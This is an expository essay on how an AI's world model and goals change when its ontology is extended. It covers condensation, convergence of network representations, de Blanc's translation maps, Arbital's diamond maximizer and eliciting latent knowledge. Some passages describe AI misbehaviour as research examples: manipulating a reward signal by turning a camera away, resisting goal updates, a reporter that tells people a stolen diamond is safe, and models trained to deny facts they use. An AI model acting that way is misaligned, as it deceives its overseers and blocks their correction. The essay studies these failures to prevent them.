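A natural latent is a single variable, whereas a world model contains many, some general and some specific. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is about how to organise a whole set of variables. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using an information desk that has to answer a fixed list of questions. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. A way of arranging the notebooks is judged only by how much text the clerk has to fetch, and less is better.

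Suppose the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explain differential equations. The clerk then fetches the explanation twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids this. But if it were also tagged with French history, the clerk would sometimes fetch it for visitors who don't need it.

In the probabilistic version, the answers are variables that Eisenstat calls givens, the notebooks are latent variables, and the amount of text is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a variable. Let L_S be the notebook whose tags are the set S. The conditioned score for a set of questions Q is

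score(Q) = Σ H(L_S | every L_T where T contains all of S and more)

The sum covers every S that shares at least one question with Q. The entropy is conditional because the clerk always fetches a specialised notebook together with the more general ones above it, so the specialised one needn't repeat what they contain. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the score equals that entropy for every set of questions.

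*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. A fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools, and each word is then equally likely to be either of the two words on that topic (cat and dog for animals, hammer and saw for tools). One word contains two bits of information, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. The table shows how many bits each of three ways to organise the notebooks uses.

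| Question | Entropy of the answer | No shared notebook | Topic notebook tagged 1, 2 and 3 | Topic notebook tagged 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the topic notebook with all three tags gives a perfect condensation. In general, a condensation is perfect if and only if it meets three conditions:

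- The notebooks tagged with a question are enough to answer it.
- The answer to any one of a notebook's questions is enough to reconstruct the whole notebook.
- Apart from the more specialised notebooks below it, a notebook depends on the others only through those that have all its tags and more.

The condition about reconstructing a notebook is redundancy again, and the condition about dependence plays the part of mediation.

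Some data have no perfect condensation. Suppose two switches control the kitchen light, each is equally likely to be up or down, and the light is on when their positions differ. Any two of the three facts (the two switch positions and whether the light is on) are independent, but together they determine the third. A shared notebook would have to contain information that each fact reveals on its own, and no such information exists. So each fact needs its own notebook, and the clerk has to fetch three bits to convey two bits of information.

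### Agreement between condensations

Two people who each make a perfect condensation of the same answers may write different notebooks. Eisenstat proved that corresponding bundles in the two collections still determine each other, where a bundle is a notebook together with all the notebooks that have its tags and more. For example, one person might write "cat" in the notebook for word 1, while the other writes only "the first of the topic's two words". Together with the topic notebook, both entries identify the same word.

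If the condensations are only nearly perfect, some information may be in notebooks with slightly different tags. The approximate theorem therefore compares a bundle in one collection with a somewhat larger bundle in the other. It bounds the remaining uncertainty by an amount that depends on how badly the two collections violate the conditions.

Any natural latent gives rise to a condensation. We put the natural latent in a notebook tagged with every observation, and we give each observation its own notebook. The score then exceeds the minimum by at most the sum of the mediation and redundancy errors. Conversely, for any group of observations in a good condensation, the collection of all notebooks tagged with at least two of them is a weaker kind of natural latent. We can reconstruct it when any one of the observations is missing, though perhaps not from a single observation. The agreement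 theorem for natural latents is therefore a special case of the theorem for condensations.

Demski stresses that the latent variables may belong to a larger space than the givens, so a new concept need not be definable in terms of the old ones. The bias of a coin, for instance, is not a function of any finite number of tosses. Ontology extension requires this freedom, but the exact theorem can't use it. In a perfect condensation, a single answer is enough to reconstruct a notebook, so every latent variable could be defined in terms of the givens. The approximate theorem allows variables that can't be defined this way, but its guarantee is strong only when the givens nearly determine them.

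This limits the robot less if we take its observations as given, rather than its old predicates. Enough trials with a spoon nearly determine whether the spoon is magnetic, but two models that agree about every past trial could still disagree about whether a pan the robot has never held near the strip is magnetic.

Visual scenes are an important unsolved case. A model of a picture might have one variable for the rough shape of a tree and others for its branches. The tree variable should be recoverable from points scattered over the picture, even if they miss a particular branch. The approximate theorem can match two models' variables one to one if the tree is much larger than its branches. But many scenes have detail at every size, with no clear gap between large and small features. The number of points is also a poor measure of how much they reveal, since a hundred clustered points show less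 of the tree than a hundred scattered ones.

A random walk shows how two models may agree when there is no such gap. Suppose one model of a 1,000-step walk records the position at step 500, then at steps 250 and 750, and keeps halving the intervals. Another model first records the position at step 480 and divides the rest differently. Someone who estimates the position at step 500 from the position at step 480 will typically be off by four or five, so these two variables don't match. But a few of one model's variables together nearly determine each variable in the other. In such a case, an owner could still translate each of the robot's concepts into a combination of their own.

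Demski mentions other limits. Condensation counts the effort of fetching information but ignores the effort of computing with it, and the rule that the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag seems artificial. The agreement also depends on the list of questions. If the robot organises its knowledge to answer questions about grip and weight, and its owner cares about hygiene, the theorem gives no reason to expect shared concepts of cleanliness.

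Kirchner calculated the score for features extracted from small language models by methods including the sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, and principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions in which the network's activity varies most. On artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no concepts, each true 15% of the time, the sparse autoencoder came 86% of the way to the ideal score. PCA did better when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, because the sparse autoencoder split that concept into separate features for words such as "gym" and "pen". The concepts that even a single network appears to contain can therefore depend on the extraction method. Kirchner did not test the agreement theorem's prediction that two representations with good scores contain the same concepts.

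### Do trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think shared concepts are largely the default in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word could refer to. Researchers also find human-interpretable features inside neural networks and can often successfully merge parts of separately trained networks.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable. They tested it on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to that image's caption, and counted how many belonged to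 the same ten images. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

The overlap was small but well above chance. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair of models, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger networks can look more similar than they are. Wide networks represent each item with many numbers, which creates chance similarities when there are only about a thousand items. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, repeated the whole procedure and measured how far the real score exceeded what chance could produce.

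They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, CKA, compares the similarities among all the items at once. After the correction, its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

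Koepke and colleagues then questioned how much the neighbour overlap shows. In a set of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and two models may agree on them only because the set contains nothing closer. Enlarging the set to 15 million items lowered the score between vision and language models from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so set size can't fully explain the drop. Given a picture of a car, for instance, the vision model may find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% as neighbours in the larger sets too, the agreement between vision and language stayed stable.

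They also compared how the models ranked all the distances among a set of photographs with long captions. A vision model and a language model agreed only 51–58% as well as two vision models did. Longer captions raised agreement only up to a length somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

Shi, Han and colleagues (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026) reply that these studies disagree partly because their measures differ in strength. Agreement on all distances implies agreement on neighbours, but not vice versa, and agreement on the ten nearest neighbours is a much stricter test among 15 million items than among 1,024. They also found that the correction for depth can distort a trend. For one family of language models, it changed a trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, the trend kept its sign, so they regard convergence on distances as an open question.

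*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks share a large-scale structure of relations even where their distances differ. Its evidence is the overlap between trees that link all the items by the shortest possible connections. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two such trees join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence beyond what comparing nearest neighbours provides.

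The newest test supports part of the original claim. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with a recent vision model. With detailed captions written by people, the language models' scores on a general-knowledge test correlated at 0.66 with their neighbour overlap with the vision model. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation was 0.46. This difference may help explain why Koepke and colleagues, who used the Wikipedia captions, found that the trend levels off for recent models. The overlap between vision and language models was just above 0.3 at best, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation between the overlap and scores on mathematics problems.

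*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement between language models is strong for the overall pattern of distances between sentences but weaker for each sentence's nearest neighbours.

Neighbour overlap only indirectly tests whether one network's concepts can be recovered from another's. A function can rearrange all the distances without losing information, so the contents of two networks with low overlap could still determine each other. Attempts to translate between networks are better evidence. Herbst and colleagues describe 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues, who connected separately trained vision and language models by training only small additional layers on a limited number of image-caption pairs. The connected models outperformed CLIP, a model trained on images and captions together.

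*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that translation between networks' representations can be very simple under strong conditions. JEPAs are networks that learn by predicting their own representation of one view of something from another view. If two kinds of data depict the same world, and the pairs of views used in training relate the same states of that world, then separately trained JEPAs learn the same representation up to a rotation. Language models that predict the next word don't train on such pairs, which may be why they match vision models only partly. An encoder with 109 million parameters that did train on such pairs matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did.

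Even a perfect translation between networks wouldn't show that their concepts fit the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that networks share a structure from the claims that the shared part is growing and that it represents the world accurately. Networks trained on the same internet data could make the same mistakes. Most of these tests also use photographs of familiar things and descriptions in ordinary words, so they mainly measure agreement on concepts people already have. An owner would most need a translation for a concept the robot had invented, which no caption would have a word for.

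## How goals stated in old terms are carried into a new ontology

A perfect translation of the owner's concepts would pick out the same things as before, but it would still leave the robot's goal incomplete, because a goal has to give a value to every state that the new model can describe. The owner's instruction to put the knives away was about drawers and racks, so it gives no value to a knife that hangs from a magnetic strip.

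### When a goal loses its terms

The standard example of an ontological crisis comes from de Blanc. Programmers build an agent that models the world using only classical physics and give it the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In the agent's ontology, the motion of atoms determines the temperature, so the goal is a function of how atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. The states of its new model may not include atoms, in which case the agent has no input for the old function and can't tell good plans from bad ones until it has a new function.

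Some changes of ontology are easier than this. If the new model only splits old states into finer ones, each finer state can keep the value of the old state it came from. For example, when the robot learns which spoons are magnetic, a magnetic spoon in the drawer can have the same value that any spoon in the drawer had before. A state that doesn't fit inside any old state, such as a spoon hanging in mid-air from the strip, has no earlier value to keep. Moving to quantum theory is harder still, because it replaces the old states altogether.

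### De Blanc's translation maps

De Blanc proposes translating states backwards. To value a new state, the agent finds the old state that corresponds to it and uses that state's value. The correspondence may be uncertain, so the translation map φ gives each new state s a probability distribution over old states t, and the new value is an average:

U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

The choice of φ should depend only on how the two models behave, since the labels on their states are arbitrary. If the models differ only in their labels, φ should match up the labels, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so. To measure how close it comes, de Blanc adds a second map, here called ψ, from old states to new ones. The agent should be able to use either model to simulate the other. For example, it can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the current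 state into old terms with φ, applying the action in the old model, and translating the result back with ψ.

Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the old and new tables of transition probabilities for action x, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables that give the probability of each observation in each state. The agent chooses the two maps that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D adds up the KL divergences of the tables' columns. The formula printed in the paper has ψA₀φ where this one has A₀φ, and φA₁ψ where this one has A₁ψ. Those can't be right, because the dimensions of the matrices don't match. In the corridor example, ψ has four columns and A₀ has three rows, so nobody could multiply them. De Blanc's prose gives the correct terms.

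The example is again the corridor of four squares, in which the agent can recognise only the two ends. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps until no small change helped. This is the best result from ten runs:

| New square | Translation into old squares | Old square | Translation into new squares |
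|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 (71.5%), 3 (27%), 1 (1.4%) |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (50.3%), 3 (49.6%) | 3 | 4 (71.5%), 3 (28.3%), 1 (0.1%) |
| 4 | 3 | 4 (right end) | 5 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | | |

Suppose the agent steps left from new square 5 to new square 4. Its starting point translates to old square 4, from which the old model predicts a move to old square 3. Translating that prediction back gives new square 4 a probability of 71.5%, which adds ln(1/0.715) ≈ 0.34 nats to the formula's total for these maps. A step left from new square 4 adds about 1.3 nats, because the maps give the correct square a probability of only 27%.

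φ maps the new ends to the old ends because the agent can see them. If φ mapped the new right end to an old middle square, the old observation table would assign zero probability to what the agent sees there, and the divergence would be infinite. The new goal is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. Most people would give this answer, although de Blanc allows that someone might conceivably prefer the square next to the end.

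### What the maps leave out

The goal in this example was easy to carry over because it concerned an end square. If the agent had wanted to stand on old square 3, square 4 would now have full value and the middle square about half. Averaging would make sense if the agent didn't know which of two old squares it was on, but an agent on the middle square knows exactly where it is. Nobody gave that square a value, and the half is a by-product of the fitting.

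De Blanc observes that translating a state from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original. The old squares come back to themselves at least 85% of the time, but the new middle square does so only 28% of the time, so the translation loses most of what the agent has just discovered.

The program also found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves. If two copies of an agent had the same experience but stopped at different optima, they could end up with different goals. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. A robot with 20 yes-or-no predicates has about a million states, and adding one predicate doubles that to two million, so φ alone would have about two trillion entries. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors.

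A commenter in the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asks why the method uses KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. In the corridor example, reversing the order wouldn't work, because the divergence would be infinite whenever a translated prediction gave any probability to an impossible move. No pair of maps can avoid this, since four states can't reproduce the behaviour of five. KL divergence may still not be the best measure, and another might favour different maps. Another commenter thinks it is premature to look for algorithms while the philosophical questions about choosing an ontology are so far from settled.

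A more basic problem, which better optimisation wouldn't fix, is that the formula depends only on predictions, so it can't account for which differences matter to people. Suppose the robot learns to distinguish bread with gluten from gluten-free bread. It slices, toasts and carries both kinds in the same way, so a map that merges them receives only a small penalty, even if gluten makes the owner ill.

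De Blanc suggests that programmers give the agent many possible ontologies, state a goal in one of them and have it translated into all the others before turning the agent on. They could then inspect the translations in advance, but only for ontologies they had already thought of.

### Goals about readings and goals about things

One way to avoid a crisis is to define an agent's goal in terms of its sensor readings, because the set of possible readings stays the same when its ontology changes. AIXI does this by maximising the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may learn to manipulate the signal instead. If the robot's goal were for its camera to show no knives on the counter, it could meet that goal by turning the camera to the wall.

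The alternative is a goal about the things that cause the readings. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why this is difficult. People care about trees, cars and other people, which are latent variables in a model of the world, meaning that people don't observe them directly. Someone who cares about the happiness of a person they will never meet wants that person to actually be happy, whatever they themselves believe. But a latent variable is part of a model and may correspond to nothing in the world. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful AI should do.

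An AI might try to learn what people value by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Wentworth describes a world in which a genocide is happening somewhere obscure. Most pictures of that world won't show the genocide, so people will rank it as highly as a world without one. They will rank a world low only if the mass graves appear in the news, and the AI may conclude that they want mass killings kept quiet. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead works only if they can predict what those actions will do. Premodern people had no concept of genetic engineering, so they couldn't have ranked it sensibly.

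If the AI plans with the human's model, its predictions may be wrong, but if it plans with its own, the variables in the human's goal may not exist there. One reader, commenting on a related essay, proposes combining the process that leads from the world to a person's model of it with the process that leads from that model to a value judgement. This would give the AI a function from the world itself to value, with no gap between ontologies. But the first process includes the person's mistakes. If the robot hides the knives behind the toaster and the owner thinks they are in the drawer, the combined function gives a high value, which is the error Wentworth wants to avoid.

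Wentworth expects many concepts to refer to something real. Any accurate model has to account for the pattern that people call trees, since we can learn about other trees by examining one. Natural latents are an attempt to make this idea precise, but they don't help with concepts that refer to nothing, such as ghosts, or with things that share only some of a concept's usual features.

### Finding diamonds in a new physics

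Yudkowsky (2015) asked in *Diamond maximizer* how to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given enormous computing power. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define. According to Arbital, the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers could still fail because they might not know what carbon ultimately consists of, or might know but be unable to find it in the agent's model.

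The second problem can arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because the AI may find a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. A program that looked for diamonds in the old representation would then find nothing. Arbital suggests searching each new model for anything that fits a description, such as a thing bonded to four others of its kind, or for whatever caused a set of labelled pictures of diamonds. Either search could return several candidates.

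Sometimes more searching wouldn't help an agent choose between ways of restating its goal in new terms. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it finds that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more than ordinary carbon. These atoms form the same bonds, and the original goal doesn't specify whether they count toward it. Arbital compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities of people but not others. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of such abilities has in effect decided how chimpanzees should be treated, perhaps without noticing.

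A commenter on Arbital's page argues that the problem comes from the choice of example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write the definition directly into the agent's ontology, which everyone agrees wouldn't work for real human values. An agent that learned from experience what a word refers to could keep learning as its model of physics changed. This seems right for cups and knives, which the robot would still recognise after learning about magnetism. It doesn't settle the carbon-14 question, because past experience with the word supports either answer.

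### Does a fixed ontology avoid the crisis?

One might object that a consistent Bayesian agent never has an ontological crisis. If its prior and its goal use the same ontology, no evidence can make the agent abandon that ontology. It will either grow more confused or, if its hypothesis space is rich enough, model the new world in the old terms. In both cases its goal assigns a value to every state it considers possible. De Blanc's agent has a crisis only because something replaces its model.

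Arbital's classical-atom agent, for example, attributes the results of quantum experiments to a simulation run by a giant computer. Its goal is still well defined, but now refers to diamonds in the universe that contains the computer. The agent would try to increase their number, though it is hard to guess how. It would place no value on diamonds made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Arbital points out that an agent which gives zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in them but considers them all equally good.

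The household robot could make a less dramatic mistake. If its camera shows a knife hanging from the magnetic strip and it has no concept of magnetism, it may conclude that the knife is lying on the rack and the camera is faulty. It would then record the knife as put away and move on to the next task.

The objection is correct that the goal never becomes undefined. But the goal can still stop matching what people meant by it, and because it remains defined, no error alerts them. The online glossary entry *ontological crisis* warns that such changes could go undetected until something goes wrong. An explicit change of ontology at least gives people a definite moment to check the goal.

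A more promising way to keep the old terms is to deny that a goal has to be about physics. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* criticises what it calls reductive utility, the view that a rational agent's preferences are a function of the universe's possible physical configurations. Without that assumption, the robot's goal could remain a function of knives and drawers, and learning about magnetism would change only the robot's predictions of how knives move. This works well when a discovery only adds detail to old states, but the robot would still need a value for the hanging knife.

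### How people cope

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster upgrades its world model to modern particle physics. The robot's goal takes a list of everyday objects as input, which the new model doesn't provide, so the program stops with an error.

People have learned particle physics and continued to function, although their everyday models resemble the robot's. In those models the self, other people and "dumb matter" are basic kinds of thing, and pain is like a label attached to a person. Selfishness is easy in such a model, because it only requires treating the object labelled "self" differently. An agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself to be selfish.

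Wei Dai suggests that people keep their old ontology and goals, and add rules for consulting physics in particular situations. On this view, they have never translated their values into physics, so nobody has had to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. But Wei Dai doubts that this approach would work in a future where minds can have countless copies or merge into groups with no clear boundaries.

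To Wei Dai, loss of religious faith, a common example of a human ontological crisis, seems at most a mild one, since a world of gods, people and matter is not very different from a world of people and matter. One commenter argues that losing something altogether is the harder case, because a valued thing that doesn't exist can't be described in more basic terms, as one that is real but not fundamental can.

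There may also be no acceptable translation. Many people dislike arbitrary moral choices, and Wei Dai notes that evolution may have put human models of the world together too haphazardly for any principled translation to work. Another commenter thinks the problem is more likely to be too many solutions, since many different translations would leave the robot collecting coins. The two views are compatible, because if many translations agree about all familiar cases but disagree about new ones, choosing one of them is still arbitrary.

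### Rescuing a goal

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default value what it consists of in the same way. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and scientists then found that heat is the disordered motion of particles. By this default, people should conclude that the moving particles are heat and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters, rather than conclude that heat does not exist and that there is nothing left to value.

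We can't choose between these responses by checking them for consistency, because neither someone who still valued warmth nor someone who had stopped would see a reason to change. Arbital appeals instead to the intuitions of people who haven't yet decided, most of whom would presumably rather keep what they care about.

Some rescues are more complicated. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers together with the heat of a fire, they would have to decide whether to go on valuing both. If they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and that this fluid made warmth good, it would be silly to look for the most similar thing in the new physics, such as electricity. Arbital recommends rescuing the feeling that came before the mistaken theory instead.

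How far back an AI should look for mistakes behind a moral belief is an open question. Arbital points out that babies aren't born believing that all sapient beings should have rights, and that people may have reached this belief partly through factual mistakes, such as believing that God created all souls equal. An AI that discarded every moral belief that came partly from a mistake might discard some of the best ones.

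The rule also requires someone to have already found out what the valued thing consists of. This is difficult even for de Blanc's temperature agent. In quantum theory, atoms keep some energy of motion even at absolute zero, so temperature and average energy of motion are different quantities. They agree closely for a gas at room temperature, where the programmers probably tested the agent, but near absolute zero the agent would have to know which one the programmers meant.

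### Asking people again

Instead of translating the old goal, the robot could ask its owner to judge the new states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when such judgements determine a goal. They assume that a person values a course of events by its features:

value = Σ (strength of the feature × how much the person likes it)

A person's feedback depends on the features they believe are present. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. An AI that knew what they believed could learn from the same feedback that they liked the hand to grasp the ball.

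Suppose the owner cares about two features of a knife, whether it is out of sight and whether it is out of a child's reach. The owner rates a knife in the drawer, which has both features, at 10 and a knife on the counter, which has neither, at 0. The two features are worth 10 together, but these ratings don't determine how much each is worth. A knife on a high magnetic strip, which is out of reach but in plain sight, could have any value. If the owner rates it at 7, being out of reach is worth 7 and being out of sight is worth 3. Lang and Forré prove in general that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about what they see linearly cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

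The robot can use different features from its owner's if a linear function turns them into the owner's in a way that fits the owner's beliefs about each observation. This would be useful after an ontology extension, because the robot could learn the goal in its new terms. Lang and Forré suggest building such models of people's beliefs from large pretrained networks, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

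A person can't give useful feedback about features they have no concept of. If a robot finds that a cleaning product damages health in a way unknown to medicine, its owner's ratings of clean kitchens won't reflect the damage. The robot would first have to explain the discovery, and how it did so could influence the owner's feedback.

The robot must also know whom to ask. According to Arbital, an agent that defines its programmers as made of carbon atoms may not be able to identify them once it finds only quantum fields. This is a smaller problem for an agent that learned to recognise people by their faces and voices, because a new theory of matter doesn't change those.

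### Goals that stay open to revision

All these methods produce a new goal, which the agent then pursues until the next change. In *The Specification Trap*, first posted in December 2025, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any fixed statement of human values is inadequate for highly capable, autonomous systems. Two of the reasons are old philosophical ones. Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose, and some values conflict without any common scale for comparing them. The third is that an AI system changes the world it works in, which can change what the terms of its goal mean.

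For example, developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. If the system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that have little to do with how it reached its answers, "transparent" could mean giving either clear explanations or faithful ones, and the training never distinguished the two. "Consent" could become ambiguous in the same way if people approve of an action only because the system has cultivated their trust. In these cases, the distinction arises from the system's own abilities rather than from a discovery about physics.

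Spizzirri argues that frequent retraining isn't enough, because the system still pursues a fixed target between updates, and the new data may use the old vocabulary. Continuously adjusting the system towards a fixed objective has the same defect. Spizzirri wants a system whose values develop through constant interaction with people, so that even the concepts it uses to understand those values can change, but admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable.

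The examples support retraining more than Spizzirri allows. Once people notice that "transparent" has two meanings, they can ask for faithful explanations and collect new data about them, so the main danger is what happens before they notice. Open revision is also risky, because a system that can change the concepts it uses to judge its values may have no stable standard for telling an improvement from a gradual corruption of its goal.

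Revising an agent's goals later also requires the agent to allow it. An agent usually has a reason to resist, since it will achieve less of its present goal if someone replaces it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify goals that removes this reason. The method starts with goals that place no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The agent then plans as if its goal would persist even when people send an update through a designated channel, so it expects to gain nothing by blocking the update.

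This would let people correct a bad translation later, provided that the agent still recognises the channel they use to send corrections. "A message from the owner" is also a concept in the robot's ontology, so an extension that changed what counts as a message or an owner could prevent people from correcting the robot.

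## Checking an extension before acting on it

People can correct a bad extension only if they notice it, preferably before the robot acts on it. Suppose the household robot reports that all the knives are "put away". Its owner needs to know whether the report describes where the knives are, or only what the owner would conclude from looking at the kitchen.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the video so far from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video they would rate highest. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take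 the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, but the predictor must somehow have represented the theft in order to predict it.

To get that information, people could train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough to label with confidence. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator translates the predictor's variables for the diamond's position into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video, so after the theft it would answer that the diamond is safe. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces them.

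Better labels help only up to a point. One person could operate the vault while trying to fool an observer, and then supply the labels. Training on these labels penalises a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. That reporter would miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to people. AI assistants could teach people the physics, but training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire the knowledge than any process people can follow. People could instead search for the change to their own concepts that gives the best predictions. In the worst case, the resulting concepts would include nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and people couldn't use them to label anything except the video itself.

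Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising features of the human simulator. The simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator. But the translator becomes more complex as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, and may end up more complex than the simulator. Another option is to penalise reporters that depend on the end of the predictor's calculation, since the theft comes before the final video. However, a thief might disable the camera first and decide later whether to steal the diamond. The predictor could then calculate first that nobody will notice a theft, and only later whether one happens.

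Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of any case in which it fails, however unlikely, so these counterexamples don't show that training would produce a human simulator. They want a method that works for systems much more capable than people, where people might not discover a failure in time.

### Can easy cases be enough?

Relying on easy cases also faces a more general objection. Suppose an automatic method could use labelled easy cases to find a reporter guaranteed never to answer yes when the truth is no, and to answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set. People could add the new case to their labels, train another predictor and repeat. No false yes would ever enter the labels, so the set of settled cases would grow. If people could always find a suitable predictor for the next round, the process would stop only when it had settled every case.

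That seems too much to expect, because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people care about. If an operation turned a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To judge both cases correctly, a method would have to treat mirroring as important for dogs but not for diamonds, even though its labels covered only ordinary cases and contained nothing about values. If this argument is right, no automatic method can offer both guarantees from easy cases alone.

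Nobody has turned this into a proof, and it has gaps. The settled set can grow forever without covering everything. A program that classifies essays might learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end, and never learn anything else. There may also be no suitable predictor for the next round. Repetition can't add information that the original labels lacked. If the process did reach distant cases, those labels and the method's assumptions would already have determined its answers there.

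A reporter could also answer "unclear", and a planner that acted only on a clear yes would leave the dog alone. But the reporter would have to detect that mirroring makes the dog's health unclear, which again requires information about what matters about dogs. Weakening the guarantee to 99.9% per round would be more realistic, but if errors were independent, the chance of getting a thousand rounds all correct would be only about 37%.

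Two possible worlds can agree on every easy case and on everything else the method can see, but differ on one hard case. A reporter that must never wrongly answer yes has to answer no to the hard case in both worlds, because it can't tell them apart. The same standard would make it impossible to learn to tell cats from dogs using photographs, yet networks learn to do this because they favour some ways of generalising over others. This suggests that a trustworthy translation is possible, but that the labels alone can't justify trusting it. Some of the justification has to come from how the reporter generalises or from what people find inside the model.

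### Reading what a network represents

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, even for argument structures it hadn't been trained on.

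Most of this knowledge was visible without a probe. The model's output probabilities for "yes" and "no" gave the right ranking 89% of the time, but "yes" was always more probable. Correcting for that bias raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues also tested whether a model could track an ant's moves across a grid. For long paths, the probe scored 58% and the output probabilities 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model probably had little knowledge for a probe to find. The gap between probing a model and asking it can be much larger on other tasks. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports that a small model scored 0.93 out of 1 at recognising rhetorical parallelism when probed, and 0.18 when asked.

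Probes don't solve the vault problem. Researchers train them on labelled cases, so a probe might find the network's representation of what people would say rather than its representation of what is true.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying knowledge of it. Methods that read the models' internal activity helped to uncover the hidden facts, but the cruder method of writing the beginning of a confession and letting the model complete it worked better.

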